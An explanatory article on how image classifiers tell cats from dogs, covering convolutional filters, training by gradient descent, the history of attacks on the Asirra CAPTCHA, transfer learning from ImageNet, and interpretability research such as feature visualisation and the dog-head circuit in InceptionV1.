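# What image classifiers use to tell cats from dogs

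## How a program learns to tell a cat from a dog

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, in this case "cat" or "dog". Programs now make this choice almost without error, even on the photos from Asirra, a 2007 Microsoft test that relied on programs being unable to do it. Engineers write a general program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts those numbers, using labelled photographs, until the program returns the right labels, so no engineer writes the rule for telling the animals apart. Anyone can print every number in the finished classifier, but researchers disagree about how the classifier uses them to tell a cat from a dog.

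### A photograph as a grid of numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, uses the example of a photo 800 pixels wide and 600 high, which comes to 1.44 million numbers. The classifier receives only these numbers.

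No single pixel value identifies a cat. All the values change when the camera moves, even though the animal is the same, and they change again with different lighting, a different pose or a cushion across half the body. Comparing photos pixel by pixel does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues show a photo beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted sideways by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same numerical distance from the original, although a person would notice the covering at once and hardly notice the shift. For reasons like these, they see "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm" for recognising a cat.

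Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* describes the problem geometrically. A greyscale image of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 numbers, which fixes one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Cat photos occupy one contorted region of that space and dog photos another, and training has to find a boundary between them.

### Filters and layers

The basic operation in a classifier is the weighted sum. The classifier multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and then adds a constant called the bias. In an example from Li and colleagues, an image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give a higher score, 437.9, so with these weights the classifier labels the image "dog".

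A classifier with only one such sum per label is weak. It in effect compares the photo with a single template of a cat, and one template cannot fit both a cat asleep in a ball and a cat facing the camera. Most of the evidence on cats and dogs comes from convolutional networks, which instead apply small weighted sums to local areas of the image, in many layers.

A filter is a small weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels of a grey image, and its weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over an even patch of wall, the terms cancel and the sum is 0. Where a dark area of value 10 on the left meets a bright area of value 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570, so this filter detects vertical edges. For colour images, a filter covers all three colour channels. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues,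 2025) describes a filter of 5 by 5 pixels, which has 75 weights and a bias. The program slides it across an image of 32 by 32 pixels, where it fits in 28 by 28 positions and produces one number at each. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a slanting edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other.

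Each sum then passes through a simple function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting number is an activation, and the filter together with this step is a neuron. Without ReLU, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The textbook Deep Learning with Python, by Matthew Watson and François Chollet (2025), shows this algebraically: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

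The second layer slides its own filters over the maps from the first. Each filter takes input from all the maps at once, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at a point. Between layers, the program usually shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block (max pooling), so a filter of the same size then covers more of the original photo.

The *Image classification* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* builds a complete cat and dog classifier from these pieces in about fifteen lines of code. All the classifier's filters are 3 by 3.

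| Step | Size of output (height × width × maps) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 180 × 180 × 3 | 0 |
| 32 filters, then pooling | 89 × 89 × 32 | 896 |
| 64 filters, then pooling | 43 × 43 × 64 | 18,496 |
| 128 filters, then pooling | 20 × 20 × 128 | 73,856 |
| 256 filters, then pooling | 9 × 9 × 256 | 295,168 |
| 512 filters | 7 × 7 × 512 | 1,180,160 |
| Average of each map | 512 numbers | 0 |
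| Final weighted sum | 1 number | 513 |

This network has 1,569,089 parameters, which are its weights and biases. Three quarters of them are in the fifth layer of filters. The final sum has 513, one weight for each of the 512 averaged activations and a bias.

### The final weighted sum

The last step is small enough to do by hand. Imagine a network that ends in three activations instead of 512, and a photo for which they come out at 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The classifier could keep one list of weights for "cat" and another for "dog" and compare the two sums. Only the difference between the sums affects the answer, though, so a single list of differences, cat weight minus dog weight, does the same work. Let the differences be 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, and leave out the bias. Then

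score = (2.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −1.2) + (1.0 × 0.3) = 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3

A positive score favours "cat" and a negative one "dog". The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

p(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) ≈ 0.79

The probability of "dog" is the remaining 0.21.

The calculation shows that the first activation added 1.6 in favour of "cat" and the second took away 0.6, but it doesn't show what the first activation stands for. That activation might be large for photos with pointed ears, with fine short fur, or with a sofa in them, and the sum would be 1.3 in each case. It might also stand for a mixture that has no name. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They found it in InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos in 1,000 classes. They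 attribute the mixture to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### Training

Before training, the weights are small random numbers and the classifier's answers are worthless. The training loop in Deep Learning with Python has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled photos from the collection.
2. Run the network on them with its present weights, which gives a probability for each photo.
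3. Compute the loss, a single number that grows with the mismatch between the probabilities and the labels.
4. Change every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss on this batch.

Then the loop starts again with another batch.

The usual loss for two labels is cross-entropy. Write y = 1 if the label is "cat" and y = 0 if it is "dog", and let p be the network's probability for "cat". The loss on one photo is

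L = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the photo above, it is 0.24 if the animal is a cat and 1.54 if it is a dog. A network that assigns 0.5 to both labels for every photo has a loss of 0.69, and training starts near that value. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, such as 4.6 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.01. The loss on a batch is the average over its photos.

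The fourth step is the hard one, because the program needs to know which way to move each weight. It could find out by trial. In an illustration from Deep Learning with Python, one weight stands at 0.3 and the loss at 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 brings the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 brings the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down. Two trials for each of 1.57 million weights would take over three million runs of the network for one small improvement. Calculus offers a much cheaper route. Each operation in the network changes its output gradually as its inputs change, so the program can work backwards from the loss and compute, for all the weights together, how steeply the loss rises or falls with each one. This list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it:

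new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope for each weight in the final sum is (p − y) × activation. If the photo in the example is labeled "cat", p − y is −0.21, and a step size of 0.1 moves the three weights from 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 to about 0.84, −1.19 and 0.32. With the same activations, the score rises to 1.41 and the probability of "cat" to 0.80. If the label were "dog", the weights would move in the opposite direction and almost four times as far.

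The weight on the largest activation changes the most. Whether an ear or a sofa produced that activation does not affect the calculation, because the formula uses only the activation, the probability and the label. In a real update, the filters in the earlier layers change at the same time and by the same method, so what the activations respond to changes along with the weights.

In Deep Learning with Python, Watson and Chollet trained a network on 2,000 photos, half of them cats, going through the whole set 50 times. By the end, it labelled nearly all of the training photos correctly, but its accuracy on new photos had stalled at around 80%. The best version during training scored 78.6% on a separate test set. The gap is due to overfitting. With almost 800 parameters for every training photo, a network can learn rules that work for those photos but fail on others. Randomly flipping, rotating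 and zooming the training photos, together with randomly switching off some activations during training (dropout), raised the test score to 83.9%. Starting from a larger network already trained on ImageNet photos raised it to 98.6%, though Watson and Chollet call that comparison not quite fair because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs.

### What the designer chooses and what training chooses

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes machine learning as searching for a program instead of writing one. Her example is noughts and crosses. A person who plays it badly can still specify the form of a strategy (it takes the moves so far and returns a legal move), let strategies compete and keep the winner. The designer supplies a space of candidate programs, a set of examples, a way of scoring candidates and a search method. For a cat and dog classifier, the space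 is the set of all possible values for the weights in a given arrangement of layers. The examples are the labelled photos, the score is the loss, and the search method is gradient descent, which sets the weights.

The code of an image classifier does not describe how cats differ from dogs. *Image classification from scratch* (Chollet, 2020) includes the full code for one classifier. It downloads the photos, discards damaged files, trains on 18,728 of the rest and then prints its result for one picture, "94.30% cat and 5.70% dog". The code specifies the number and kind of layers, the loss, the step size and the number of passes through the photos. The words "cat" and "dog" appear in the names of files and folders and in the line that prints the answer, but no line mentions ears, muzzles or fur. If the two folders held photos of teapots and bicycles, the same code would train a classifier for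 those. A reader who understood every line would know how the program arrived at 94.30%, but not what in the picture that number depended on.

The network's decision process is in its weights, which have no labels explaining what they do. The weights also vary between training runs because each run starts from different random numbers. In the *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Watson and Chollet feed a new cat photo to their trained network and plot the activations layer by layer. One first-layer channel appears to detect diagonal edges, but they warn that the channels may differ for readers who train their own copy. They still reject the common description of such networks as black boxes, because what convolutional networks learn is well suited to visualisation. Quanta Magazine reports that very large networks have so many parameters that it is hard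 to know what any part does. Depth also makes networks harder to interpret. A person can often recognise a first-layer filter's pattern at a glance because the filter acts directly on pixels, whereas a fifth-layer filter acts on 256 maps that themselves need interpreting.

Convolutional networks no longer dominate the field. Transformers, a different layered design, overtook them in 2021, according to Li and colleagues. As with convolutional networks, the designer writes part of a transformer and training fills in the rest, so the same difficulty applies.

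### Three questions in one

The arithmetic behind a classifier's decision can always be described completely. In the textbook network, each of the 7 × 7 = 49 positions in the last set of maps depends on a window of 78 by 78 pixels, less than a fifth of the photo. Deeper networks have larger windows, often larger than the photo. The textbook network averages the maps and then takes the weighted sum, which gives the same number as taking the weighted sum at each position and then averaging. Its score is therefore exactly the mean of 49 local scores, plus the bias, and no step compares one window's place in the photo with another's. This arithmetic doesn't show what a window must contain to raise its score.

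The question can also mean which properties of a photo change the classifier's answer. To find out, an experimenter covers the ears, swaps the background or replaces the fur with another texture, and records whether the label changes. These experiments don't require access to the model's weights, but they test only the changes someone thought to make, and an altered photo may be unlike anything in the training set.

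The question can also be what the activations inside the network represent, such as whether a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to snouts and little else. Olah and colleagues use "feature" for the property that such a neuron or combination responds to, and "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them. They argue that most features in the networks they studied make sense to a person who examines them long enough, but acknowledge that many other researchers doubt this.

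The features that individual neurons detect can be a poor guide to the features that affect the label. A neuron might respond reliably to whiskers but have no effect on the label because every weight leading on from it is zero. A tint might flip the label even though no neuron responds to colour alone, because it shifts hundreds of activations slightly. Olah and colleagues remark that the field lacks clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector whose output merely correlates with the object's presence. Some of the dispute about cats and dogs arises because one side reports what it found inside a network and the other reports what happened when it altered the photos.

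Researchers have proposed four views of what these classifiers rely on. The first is that networks detect parts of the animal, such as eyes, ears and snouts, and combine them into a head or a body. The second is that they rely mainly on texture and local pattern, especially fur, and little on overall shape. The third is that they use faint regularities in the pixels that predict the label but that people cannot see. The fourth is that they rely mainly on accidents of the photo collection, such as a kind of background that happens to appear with one of the two animals.

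## Why learned features replaced designed ones

Engineers chose what the first cat and dog classifiers would measure. For example, a program might check whether a certain shade of brown appeared in the top left corner of the photo. These measurements are called designed features, and training only set how much weight each one got. In a convolutional network, training also produces the measurements, which are called learned features. In 2007, experts doubted that a program could tell cats from dogs in photos with much better than 60% accuracy. By early 2014, the best program used learned features and was 98.9% accurate.

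### A test that programs were supposed to fail

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it has to be easy for people and hard for software. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) proposed one that showed visitors 12 photos of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. In their user studies, people solved it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. Petfinder, a site that finds homes for homeless animals, supplied three million photos that shelter workers had already sorted into cats and dogs, in exchange for an "adopt me" link under each. The size of the collection also mattered. An older test called KittenAuth used fewer than 100 pictures, which Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda point out is few enough for an attacker to label by hand.

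A program that guesses at random gets each photo right half the time and all 12 right once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts. In an informal poll, computer vision experts thought that accuracy above 60% would be difficult without a major advance in the field, according to a description of Asirra reproduced on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. Even at 60%, a program would pass only about once in 459 attempts (1/0.6¹²).

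Elson and colleagues estimated a program's chances as even lower, at no better than 1 in 54,000. Random guessing would beat those odds on a single set of 12 photos, so the figure presumably includes the extra safeguards they proposed to widen the gap between people and programs.

### Colours and texture tiles

A year later, Golle reached 82.7% accuracy in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), using two sets of measurements that have little to do with animals.

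The first set recorded which colours appeared where. Golle's program divided the photo into a grid of cells and the range of possible colours into bins, then noted for each cell whether any pixel fell into each bin. It did this three times, using 1,000 colour bins for the whole photo, 640 for a 3 by 3 grid, and 360 for a 5 by 5 grid. That makes 1,000 + 5,760 + 9,000 = 15,760 yes-or-no values per photo. A classifier that used only these values was right 77.1% of the time.

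The second set of features used 5,000 tiles of 5 by 5 pixels, cut from the photos. For each tile, the program found the best match in a new photo and recorded how much the two differed. A tile of fine grey stripes would probably give a small difference for a tabby and a large one for a black Labrador. The tile features alone gave 80.4% accuracy, and the two sets together gave 82.7%.

At 82.7%, a program passes the 12-photo test about one time in ten, because 0.827¹² ≈ 0.10. An attacker's program can try again as often as the website allows, so this was enough for Golle to advise against using Asirra without safeguards. (Another attack ignored the animals and used side information such as the size of the image file.)

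Each of Golle's measurements has a plain meaning, such as whether any pixel in the bottom right cell is pale orange, but the classifier as a whole is harder to interpret. Golle classified the photos from these measurements using support vector machines, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of points. When the boundary is curved, as it was here, the method scores a new photo by its similarity to training photos, so no single weight measures how much pale orange counts. The measurements also cover the entire picture, so the orange may belong to the cat or to the carpet.

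### A face on springs and a count of fur patterns

In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues described a classifier that used measurements of the animal itself. They first assembled the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of 7,349 photos, covering 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds with about 200 photos each. They threw out photos that were badly lit or off centre, and photos of pets in clothes. For each remaining photo, annotators recorded the breed, outlined the body and drew a box around the head.

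The first half of the classifier is a model of a face. It has one large template for the whole face and eight smaller templates for details, each connected to the large one by an imaginary spring. Each template describes the directions of the edges in a patch of the image. The program looks for the placement in a photo where the templates fit well and the springs stretch little. A cat with unusually wide-set ears therefore loses a few points for the stretch but still matches.

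Parkhi and colleagues modelled only the face because the rest of the animal bends too much. In a standard detection contest, a model of the same kind had searched for whole animals and scored 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs, against 54% for bicycles. (The score, average precision, rewards a program for finding the objects without false alarms.)

The classifier used two face models, one trained on cats and the other on dogs. Each model scored a photo by the best match to its kind of face anywhere in the picture. A weighted sum of the two scores labelled 94.2% of the Oxford test photos correctly.

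The other half of the classifier describes fur. The program takes a small patch every six pixels, describes the edges in it, and assigns it to the most similar of 4,000 typical patches, then counts how often each typical patch occurs. Counts over the whole image and its four quarters gave 82.6% accuracy. Adding separate counts for the head raised this to 85.1%, and then adding separate counts for the body raised it to 87.8%, so the fur measurements became more useful as the program located the animal more precisely.

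Face and fur together scored 95.1%, or 95.4% when Parkhi and colleagues replaced the program's own outlines of the animal with the hand-drawn ones. Fur added only about one point to the score from the face alone. Fur accounted for most of the accuracy in naming the breed out of all 37, where it scored 54.1% alone and adding the face scores raised that by less than three points.

The face model alone scored 92.9% on 24,990 photos from Asirra, enough to pass about four in ten of its tests. Parkhi and colleagues trained on none of Asirra's photos, whereas Golle had trained on 8,000.

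This classifier is the easiest to interpret of those that did well on the task. For any photo, an engineer can print the cat-face and dog-face scores, mark where the templates matched and check whether those places are on the animal's face. If the dog-face model has matched a crumpled blanket, the engineer can see what caused the mistake. The designers chose the kind of measurement by hand, but the classifier learned its templates from the boxed heads, and an automatic grouping procedure produced the 4,000 typical patches.

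A classifier can reach 77% accuracy on this task from colour presence alone, 80% from texture tiles and 94% from face shape, though these figures don't all come from the same photos. Cat and dog photos evidently contain several kinds of evidence, each good enough for a fairly accurate classifier. A later network that scores 98% could be using any of them or a mixture, and its accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

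### AlexNet

The turning point came the same year in a much larger task, the annual contest to classify ImageNet photos. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won it with a convolutional network of about 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. A single copy of the network mislabeled 40.7% of the validation photos, and averaging seven copies lowered this to 36.7%, as Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) report in *DeCAF*. With five guesses per photo, which the contest allowed, the single copy missed 18.2%. Donahue and colleagues judged that designed features based on edge directions, the type used in both halves of the Oxford classifier, had probably reached a plateau.

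According to *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), the advantage of such networks is that training covers the whole path from pixels to labels, so nobody has to design a suitable set of measurements. The main disadvantage the paper names is a "ravenous appetite for labeled training samples". A network with 60 million parameters would overfit badly if it were trained on only a few thousand photos of pets.

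### The Kaggle contest

In autumn 2013 Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions, released 25,000 labelled photos from Asirra, half of them cats, and invited its members to beat the test. BigDATAwire's launch report (2013) cited Golle's 2008 paper for a state of the art of 82.7%, although the Oxford group had already reached 92.9%. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* reports that Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, using OverFeat, the deep learning library he had written during his PhD. At that accuracy a program passes the 12-photo test about 88% of the time.

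| Classifier | What it measures | Accuracy on one photo | Chance of passing 12 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Nothing | 50% | 0.02% |
| Golle | Colours in grid cells, distances to texture tiles | 82.7% | 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues | Match to a cat face and to a dog face | 92.9% | 41% |
| Sermanet | Learned features | 98.9% | 88% |

Learned features may not account for all of the increase from 92.9% to 98.9%, because the training data also differed. The Kaggle contestants could train on 25,000 photos from the same source as the test photos, which the Oxford group did not do. Many contestants also started with networks that other people had already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photos.

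An entrant who finished eighth out of 215 describes the method in FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master*. He ran every cat and dog photo through OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. For each photo, he recorded the 4,096 activations just before the layer that chooses among the 1,000 classes. He then trained a new classifier, in the simplest case a single weighted sum, to label each photo "cat" or "dog" from those numbers. He did the same with the DeCAF network, which Donahue and colleagues had released, and combined the votes of nine such classifiers. Each scored between 97% and 98% on photos he had held back. The second-placed entry also seems to have used DeCAF.

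A perfect score was probably impossible. FastML looked at the pictures on which the nine classifiers disagreed most and found four that contained no animal, only the words "no photo available".

### Why features for 1,000 classes worked for two

A network's early layers depend little on the labels it learns. According to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), networks trained on photos nearly always end up with first-layer filters that respond to edges at various angles or to blobs of colour, whichever photos and loss function the engineers use. The last layer is specific to the training classes, with one output for each, and the features change from general to specific somewhere in between. The Kaggle contestants discarded the most specific part of the network and kept the rest.

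Most of the later layers also suited the new task. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and several are kinds of cat. A network that can distinguish a beagle from a basset hound, and a tabby from a Siamese, already produces different activations for these animals, so the new classifier only has to learn which combinations go with cats and which with dogs.

The features also worked on tasks less similar to ImageNet. Donahue and colleagues froze the weights of a network built like AlexNet and trained simple classifiers on its activations for other photo collections. On Caltech-101, which covers about 100 kinds of object, they used 30 training photos per class and reached 86.9%. The best earlier method, which combined five designed features, had reached 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network had reached 65.5%. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that neither earlier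 method used an outside collection the size of ImageNet, so the gap with the two-layer network reflects both the extra photos and the extra layers.

In Donahue and colleagues' network, activations from the deeper sixth and seventh layers also worked much better than those from the fifth. When they plotted photos by first-layer activations, unrelated kinds of object were mixed together, but sixth-layer activations placed related kinds near each other.

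Reuse also leaves fewer parameters to train on the cat and dog photos. A weighted sum of 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, including its bias, so with 25,000 photos there are about six photos per parameter. The textbook network that overfitted had almost 800 parameters per photo.

Learned features are harder to interpret than designed ones. The last step of a reused network has the same form as the Oxford group's face classifier, a weighted sum that anyone can print. The face classifier's sum has two inputs, and its designers can say what each one measures. The reused network's sum has 4,096 inputs, which come from training on other photos with other labels, and nobody chose what any of them would respond to. Entrants didn't need to know what the inputs responded to. FastML's account of finishing eighth covers layer numbers, scaling and voting, but not whether the 4,096 numbers reflect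 ears, muzzles or fur.

### Cats and dogs as an exercise

By 2025, researchers were using the task mainly to test other ideas. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes a way to score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer, and tests it on a reused network called VGG16. With new final layers trained on 20,000 photos, the network classified 98% of 5,000 others correctly. In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2026) wanted a classifier that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. They started from a reused network that misclassified 2.5% of the Kaggle photos, or about 2% after further training. These scores, like the 98.6% in Watson and Chollet's textbook, are slightly below Sermanet's from 2014, but none of this work was meant to set a record.

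The number of labelled photos needed for a good result has fallen much further. *mlr3torch* (2026), which describes a software package, includes a tutorial on the Kaggle task that uses just 200 photos, with a third held back for testing. The tutorial starts with a network trained on ImageNet and trains it on the remaining photos for five passes. In the first two passes, only the new final layer changes, and accuracy stays below 40%. Once all the weights can change, accuracy rises to 96% on the third pass and 100% on the fourth. The test covers only 67 photos, so the true error rate could still be up to about 4%.

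Telling breeds apart is still harder than telling cats from dogs. *Fine-Grained Cat Breed Recognition with Global Context Vision Transformer* (2026) reports 92.0% accuracy on the cat breeds in the Oxford photos. In 2012, the Oxford group's classifier reached 63.5% on its 12 cat breeds without using the hand-drawn outlines.

Small sets of photos are enough only when the network has already learned from a large one. *ESPFormer* (2025) compares several transformers, apparently trained from random weights, on cat and dog photos. With 1% of the training photos, the standard design scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and the best variant scored 55.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a similar contrast for a small classification task with 30 training images. A new final layer scored 98.1% with frozen ImageNet features and 69.5% with features from a small practice network.

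The tutorial's classifier was trained on 133 photos, enough to adjust its existing features but almost certainly too few to create them. Most of what such a classifier can detect in a cat or a dog was learned from ImageNet, so studies of networks trained on ImageNet are relevant even when they don't cover telling cats from dogs.

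## The view that networks detect parts of the animal

The main evidence that networks detect parts of the animal comes from Olah and colleagues, who spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1. They report that early layers respond to edges and curves, later layers to fur, eyes, ears and snouts, and still later layers to whole heads. The network has many neurons for dogs because so many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

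One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many photos through the network and look at the ones that activate it most, but this can't separate things that nearly always appear together. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discusses a neuron that responds to photos of dogs' heads. It might detect heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Feature visualisation addresses this problem by making a new image in which everything is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

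### Climbing the gradient of an activation

Training changes the weights and leaves the photos alone. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and read off the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Work backwards through the network, as in training, to find how steeply the activation rises or falls with each pixel.
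4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, the program looks for

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and "argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest.

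The edge filter from the first section, whose weights w run from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, shows why the penalty is necessary. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, so without a penalty there is no best image. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, counting mid-grey as 0, the slope for each pixel becomes w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w / (2λ). With λ = 0.5, the best image is the filter itself, dark on the left and bright on the right. A pixel in the right column that starts at 0 and moves with a step size of 0.1 goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and approaches 1.

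No such formula exists for deeper neurons. The slopes change from step to step as different neurons switch on and off, and the climb could end on a minor peak that depends on the starting noise. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and checked whether this happened. Their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They rescaled the image after every step to keep its overall strength constant, instead of subtracting a penalty. For each neuron, they started from nine random images, and most of the climbs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also fed each neuron's pattern to the other neurons and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was made for.

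In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, and they say they were the first to do so. They maximised the score of a whole class instead of a hidden neuron's activation, and used the squared pixel values as the penalty. They chose the score over the probability because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

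That problem is hard to avoid in a classifier with only two labels. The textbook network's single output is in effect a cat score minus a dog score, so an image that maximises it is selected for being unlike a dog as well as like a cat. Such an image would show what the network uses to separate the two animals, which may not be what a cat looks like.

### What the penalties and random shifts do

A penalty on squared pixel values limits the image's contrast but doesn't make it recognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several more penalties that together gave clearer images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reviewed the approach in *Feature Visualization* (2017), using InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

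When an image is adjusted step by step to increase a neuron's response, with no other constraints, it fills with fine, meaningless speckle that the neuron responds to strongly. Pooling and filters that skip positions seem to be part of the cause. Calculating gradients backwards through these operations gives some pixels much larger gradients than their neighbours, so a checkerboard pattern builds up. Some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photos tends to appear eventually, but the speckle dominates.

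One remedy is to penalise the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of ten pixels that alternate between 0 and 10, these add up to 9 × 100 = 900. A single sharp edge from 0 to 10 gives a total of 100, and an even slope from 0 to 10 gives about 11. The penalty therefore removes speckle, but it also tends to blur the sharp edges that real animals have.

With random shifts, the program instead moves, turns and rescales the image by small random amounts before each step. Speckle seems to depend on how the pixels line up with the network's grid, so a pattern that works in one position fails when it moves by a pixel or two, while an eye remains recognizable. Over many steps, only patterns that tolerate the shifts build up. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and then 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees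 and changes of scale of up to 5%. They also had the program adjust waves of different widths instead of single pixels, which reduced the speckle further. They couldn't tell whether using waves only speeds up the optimization or also changes its result.

The most realistic pictures come from adding a second network that has learned what photos look like, but then nobody can be sure which details come from the network under study. If the second network was trained on many photos of dogs, it may add a face to a patch of fur.

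Critics of the parts view can also point to the need for restraints. The neuron responds strongly to the speckle, so they can reasonably ask why the clean picture should count as what the neuron detects. *Feature Visualization* treats the speckle as a kind of cheating because such patterns don't occur in real life. A later section discusses whether real photos contain fainter patterns of that sort and whether classifiers use them.

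A clean picture can mislead too. One neuron in InceptionV1 produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then had the program make several images at once and rewarded it for making them differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upwards. What they had in common was the texture of fur. Photos supported this reading, since the neuron also responded to a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The single picture had suggested a part of the animal where the neuron mostly detected a texture. (Later experiments tested whether people can predict a neuron's behaviour from such pictures at all.)

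### A cat neuron found without labels

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to a recognisable thing comes from a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was trained to reconstruct each frame from its own activations while keeping those activations sparse. It had a billion connections and took three days to train on 1,000 computers.

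Le and colleagues then searched the network for a neuron that separated cat faces from everything else. Their test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, so always answering "no cat" would be correct for 64.8% of them. The best neuron classified 74.8% correctly. They ran feature visualisation on this neuron and judged the resulting image to be a cat's face.

The neuron is a poor cat detector, wrong on one image in four. Even that score is slightly inflated, because the best neuron and the best of 20 cut-off points were chosen using the test images themselves. However, an untrained copy of the network was scored the same way and its best neuron reached only 66.0%, so most of the gain came from training. In a further check, a neuron for human faces scored 81.7%. When the network was trained again without the frames that contained faces, the best neuron scored 72.5%, about the same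 as a simple template.

The experiment shows that cat faces are common and regular enough in ordinary video for a network to develop a neuron for them without labels. A classifier trained on labels might not use such a neuron, because an easier cue might be enough to predict the labels.

### From edges to whiskers

InceptionV1 is a better test because labels did shape its features. Its first five layers contain 1,056 neurons. The first layer has the usual detectors for edges and colours, and by the third, some neurons respond to lines, corners and very small curves. The fourth layer combines these into circle detectors, including some for small circles that work as eye detectors. The fifth layer has neurons that respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, and crude detectors for very small heads.

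Neuron 372 in the fifth layer appears to respond to whiskers that point to the left. An automatic method that compares a neuron's activations with objects people have marked in photos gives "cat" as its best match, presumably because such whiskers are most visible on cats. A label based on correlation alone can therefore overstate how much of the animal a neuron detects. Left-pointing whiskers are the kind of feature that the parts view predicts, and a cat and dog classifier built on InceptionV1 could give this neuron a large weight.

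### The dog-head circuit

The most detailed evidence about a whole head is a circuit that Olah and colleagues found across four layers of InceptionV1. For three of those layers, the circuit has two parallel pathways, one for dogs' heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each neuron in one pathway has a mirror image in the other. Neurons receive positive weights from the previous layer of their own pathway and negative weights from the other pathway, so strong evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing pathway. Both pathways feed into neurons in the circuit's last layer that respond to a head facing either way.

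A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the effect of the negative weights. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. After one round of mutual inhibition, the left neuron's activation is ReLU(l − r) and the right neuron's is ReLU(r − l). The final neuron adds these two activations. The last column gives the result for a neuron that adds l and r directly.

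| Image | l | r | Left neuron | Right neuron | Final neuron | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Jumble of both | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The final neuron responds equally to both real heads and does not respond to the jumble, whereas the simple sum is highest for the jumble. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, though the real weights are less tidy.

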